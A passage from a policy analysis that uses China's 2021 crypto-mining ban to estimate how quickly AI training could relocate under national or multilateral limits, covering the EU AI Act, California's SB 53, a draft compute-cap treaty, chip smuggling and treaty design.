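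Renting chips abroad is faster than anything miners managed in 2021, but only for jobs that fit into the available space. In mid-2026, 0.7% of the space that Johor's operators rent out was vacant. Even if that rate applied to all 1,110 MW, only about 8 MW would have been free, and vacant space doesn't include chips. A developer that needed a gigawatt would have to persuade other customers to give up capacity or wait for new sites. Bangkok and Jakarta had vacancy rates above 20%, but many of their data centres are small. Cushman & Wakefield's 2024 update puts about 90% of the sites in its group of developing markets, which includes Bangkok, below 10 MW.

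## What the evidence implies for restrictions agreed by several countries

China's miners could escape the 2021 ban by leaving the country. When several countries agree on a restriction, AI developers have fewer places to go. A rule can also still apply after a developer moves abroad, depending on whether it covers a site, the chips, the company that trains a model or the sale of the finished model.

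### What a rule can attach to

The bans all applied to mining sites. Officials could enforce them by cutting off power or refusing permits, but they had no control over a machine once it crossed the border.

Few governments can choose freely among the alternatives. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the United States has jurisdiction over leading developers, and the European Union over a market where those developers want to sell. A country with neither can control only the data centres on its own territory. It can pass laws that cover computing abroad, but they are hard to enforce and other states may contest them.

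The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. A developer that moves its training from France to Malaysia therefore keeps the same duties if it still sells the model in the EU. But the Act mostly exempts research and development before release, and it doesn't ban large training runs.

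An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk AI systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU's AI Office still gained its full investigation and enforcement powers on 2 August, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

California's SB 53 defines the AI developers it covers by the models they train and their revenue, not by where their chips are. It covers general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Secure Privacy explains that a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model, and that a "large" one has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state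 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Because these assessments cover internal use, the law can apply before a model goes on sale.

California's SB 53 requires disclosure but sets no limit on training. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may go further. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September 2026 for recommendations on mandatory independent checks and kill switches. Meanwhile, a federal task force is targeting California's AI laws.

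*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed rule on chips and training runs, a draft treaty that no government has adopted. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that already exist, the ban on further training would start at 10²³ FLOP.

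Members would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and put it in a monitored facility. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and an international technical body would have to approve the move. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep running old models.

The training ban is strict. It starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, and developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the ban's threshold by mid-2025. The chip limit supports the ban because 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴.

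Scher and colleagues, who published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route in which the United States and China first track their own chips and later notify each other of major training runs.

| What the rule attaches to | Example | What happens if training moves abroad |
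|---|---|---|
| Site | China's mining ban | The rule no longer applies |
| Market | EU AI Act | The rule still applies if the developer sells in the EU |
| Company | SB 53 | The rule still applies if California has jurisdiction over the developer |
| Chips and training runs | Draft by Scher and colleagues | The rule still applies in member countries, and non-members can't buy members' chips |

Other treaty proposals differ mainly in who would join and how they would enforce the limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have members negotiate a new international organisation to enforce the cap. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a pact among the United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips, with limits on hardware exports to countries that stay out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests either controlling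 the supply of chips or building the limit into the hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with national rules for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It adds international bodies modelled on those for nuclear technology and an American-led partnership of allies.

### How long relocation would take

A simple formula shows what determines the speed of relocation:

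time to relocate = (displaced capacity − spare capacity outside the coalition) ÷ capacity built outside per quarter

Suppose a restriction displaces 5 GW of AI training, countries outside the coalition have 0.5 GW to spare, and they build 1 GW every quarter for the displaced developers:

(5 − 0.5) ÷ 1 = 4.5 quarters, or about 14 months

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The steady building rate is based on the mining record, in which hashrate returned by 3 to 4 EH/s a week for months. A rate of 1 GW a quarter is fairly generous, because the displaced developers would need all the new capacity of a region like Europe to reach it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI capacity will grow from around 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW by 2031, which also averages about 1 GW a quarter.

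The calculation also assumes that developers can move their chips out of the coalition. If they can't, new buildings abroad stay empty until they find other chips. If they can buy enough on the open market to fill 0.25 GW a quarter, relocation takes 18 quarters, or four and a half years.

If the coalition also stops exports of new chips, smuggling may be the main source left. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is 0.9 GW, or 0.07 GW a quarter over the 13 quarters since the American export controls began. At that rate, relocation would take 16 years. The top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100s, would cut that to six to seven years.

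Better algorithms would shorten all these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall by a factor of three each year. After *t* quarters, matching what 5 GW could do at the start would take only:

capacity needed = 5 GW × 3^(−t/4)

After a year, the requirement has fallen to 1.7 GW. The last column of the table shows when capacity outside the coalition would be enough to meet the requirement as it falls.

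| Case | Displaced | Spare outside | Added per quarter | Quarters to relocate | Quarters if algorithms keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5 GW | 0.5 GW | 1 GW | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| More spare capacity | 5 GW | 2 GW | 1 GW | 3 | 1.4 |
| Slower building | 5 GW | 0.5 GW | 0.5 GW | 9 | 3.2 |
| Larger restriction | 20 GW | 0.5 GW | 1 GW | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| Installed chips can't leave | 5 GW | 0.5 GW | 0.25 GW | 18 | 4.2 |
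| No chip exports, only smuggling | 5 GW | 0.5 GW | 0.07 GW | 64 | 6.1 |

Chip controls lengthen the delay greatly if algorithms stop improving, but by only about a year if algorithms keep improving at the past rate. The one-year estimate is probably too low, because researchers also need chips for experiments and most chips would be inside the coalition. Still, better algorithms would weaken chip controls, which is why the draft treaty restricts some AI research as well as hardware.

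Construction could also speed up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months worldwide. If construction outside the coalition grew that fast, the time in the starting example would fall from four and a half quarters to about three.

The formula describes how a large part of the industry relocates, but a single banned training run could move much sooner. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 H100s using about 1.4 megawatts would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. Many existing data centres could host that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 100,000 H100s and 140 megawatts to finish in the same time. A coalition that sets a lower threshold can therefore rely less on a shortage of sites abroad.

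### Which countries would have to join

According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The table shows how much AI computing outside each coalition would have to grow to replace everything inside it. After China's mining ban, mining outside China had to grow by 85% to replace the mining inside it.

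| Coalition | Share of AI computing power | Growth needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| China alone | 10% | 11% |
| United States alone | 72% | 257% |
| United States and China | 82% | 456% |
| United States, China and the chip-making countries | More than 82% | More than 456% |

These are upper limits, because a restriction on training would not stop other AI work. China's share could also be underestimated. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's separate data on Chinese computing clusters as a minimum, because they include only verified systems.

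If the United States alone banned AI training, the rest of the world would struggle to house the displaced training. But foreign developers wouldn't need to take it over to catch up. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. Unlike rival miners, who replaced lost hashrate by adding machines, rival AI developers could overtake a halted developer with the chips they already have.

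An American rule could still reach well beyond American sites if it also applied to American companies' data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

**An agreement between the United States and China** would stop nearly all of today's frontier training. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the two countries account for almost all the estimated computing behind leading models. Scher and colleagues think that, without enforcement elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

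Chips are one reason it might. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If American and Chinese buyers stopped ordering chips and the factories sold their whole output elsewhere, the rest of the world could receive more than five times as much as it does now (100 ÷ 18). The real increase would be smaller, because buyers in both countries would still want chips for permitted work. The United States could also block sales by Nvidia, an American company that supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power.

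A coalition that also included Taiwan, the Netherlands, and South Korea (whose companies make most of the memory for AI chips) would cut non-members off from nearly all new AI chips. At the current growth rate, half of all AI computing power is less than about nine months old, so controlling new chips soon matters more than controlling old ones. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if their share of the total is shrinking. Existing chips outside the coalition could still be used to train models well above 10²⁴ FLOP.

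A coalition of the United States and the chip-making countries would be weaker without China. China could keep training on the chips it has, though its own industry could replace little of the lost supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

### Whether limits only displace training

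AI companies have used the threat of relocation to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with little oversight. In a submission on British copyright law, OpenAI also argued that companies weigh such rules when deciding where to train models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* rejects the broader case for deregulation and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth.

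Evidence from mining supports the displacement argument. Within weeks, China lost the large mines that had operated openly, and George and colleagues estimate that the American increase alone offset about a third of the fall in electricity use. But weak rules alone don't explain where miners went. Most of the displaced mining seems to have gone to the United States, which offered sites, capital and legal security, while Iran lost almost all its measured hashrate despite having cheaper power.

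AI developers would probably be at least as selective as miners about where they move, because they have far more money at stake in each site. A coalition therefore needs to worry more about the few countries that have chips, power and a government developers trust than about every country with lax laws. The risk of displacement is partly a reason to recruit those few countries as members.

Chip controls have also displaced some computing, but the displacement has had limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes Sastry and colleagues, who expected buyers to respond to controls by smuggling chips, using uncontrolled ones or renting computing power from cloud companies. Chinese firms have done some of this, including training models in Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of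 exports to China.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the AI computing power smuggled into China equals about a third of the country's total, but only about 4% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. Smuggling on that scale can keep a determined country competitive in AI, but it can't supply enough chips to relocate most of the world's AI training.

Even governments that fear displacement may not agree on a common rule. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects countries to weigh the risk that companies will exploit differences between national rules against the drawbacks of a fragmented system. As a result, countries with similar interests may form clubs, but competition between their governments makes harmonisation harder.

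### Whether chip supply and visible sites make joint limits workable

Supporters of a joint restriction think AI computing is easier to control than mining because it depends on a few factories and very large sites. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, and think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

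In China, orders to power companies quickly closed the biggest mines, while small and hidden sites kept running. But small sites are less useful for AI training than for mining. A hundred mining machines earn their share of Bitcoin's payout wherever they are, whereas 100 H100s would need more than 30 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Small sites are therefore a serious problem mainly for a coalition that sets a low threshold. Owners could also spread hardware across sites below the reporting threshold, so a treaty can't rely on site registration alone.

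Large sites can persist too. The later growth of mining in Xinjiang probably depended on local officials who tolerated it, and satellite images don't help if the government that receives them is unwilling to act. The draft treaty therefore lets members request inspections at short notice and commits the United States and China to checking each other with their own intelligence services.

The mining bans provide much less evidence about how well chip controls work, because China never tried them. When it banned mining in 2021, all the major makers of mining machines were in mainland China, but the government let them keep exporting. If it had blocked exports of both new and used machines, hashrate abroad would probably have recovered much more slowly.

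A restriction gives other countries a reason not to join, because it makes the sites they permit more valuable. *Courting the “compute neutrals”* (Seer and Tseng) describes Malaysia as a critical point in the diversion of chips to China. Kazakhstan turned against cryptocurrency miners only after they had strained its grid. A country hosting AI training might be less likely to turn against it, because it could plan its power supply better and would have much more investment to lose.

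The draft treaty offers members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and denies non-members advanced chips. Sanctions are available if that isn't enough. These incentives should work best on countries that have few chips. Countries with large existing stocks could refuse to join for longer, and developers would most want to move to those countries.

China gave miners days or weeks to shut down, and their machines ended up with new owners, in foreign warehouses and at hidden sites. A sudden ban that left AI chips idle would recreate the conditions that drove miners abroad, and the chips' owners could easily afford to ship them by air.

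### How to design a joint restriction

Member countries should control chip exports before they limit training. In 2021, some Chinese miners had machines in Kazakhstan within a month of the government's first announcement. The draft treaty allows 120 days to register chips, which is long enough to fly them out. The treaty also requires approval for transfers, which should prevent this, but officials can't easily notice missing chips until they have a list of the chips that were there. The long public negotiations before the treaty took effect would be even riskier. MIRI's staged route is better in this respect, because countries would begin tracking chips years before they limited training.

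Once export controls are in place, longer notice would let cloud companies find permitted work for their chips and give owners less reason to hide them. But developers might rush to finish large training runs before the deadline. Mining has no equivalent problem, because past hashes don't help a miner win new blocks, whereas a finished model remains useful after training stops.

Registration has to be safe for owners who comply. Kazakhstan's registered miners were easier to shut down than their undeclared competitors, so owners learned to stay hidden. The draft treaty partly avoids this problem by letting registered data centres continue permitted work under private ownership. It would lose that advantage if members later used the register to close sites that had followed the rules.

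Export controls need to cover used chips and chip-making equipment as well as new chips. Otherwise, a restriction could send large amounts of second-hand hardware to countries outside the agreement. The draft also treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so owners can't write off chips and then sell them.

A coalition should also know how much spare capacity non-members have when the restriction begins, because developers can use that capacity immediately, whatever happens to chip exports afterwards. It therefore makes sense to first recruit countries that already have many AI chips and ready data centres.

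Power monitoring can find large sites but can't enforce the treaty's chip limit, because sixteen H100s draw only about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as seven mining machines. To find groups that small, officials would need sales records, mandatory reporting and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need physical access to check what a large site is computing. They think chips that can securely report their own use would take another two to five years to develop.

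Remote access needs a separate rule, because export controls don't cover chips rented abroad. A coalition could require its cloud companies to identify large customers and add up their training operations across all sites, including those in non-member countries. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe a related idea, where the data centre checks for legal compliance when a customer's code and data arrive. Since five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, the United States could impose much of this on its own, though it would have less influence over foreign cloud companies in non-member countries.

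The thresholds would also need regular revision. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that rules based on training miss the computing a model uses afterward, when it works on a task, which is a growing source of capability. Better algorithms also let developers do more below any fixed limit. If better algorithms kept cutting the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds a year, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. By then the treaty would cover equipment in many small businesses and university departments.
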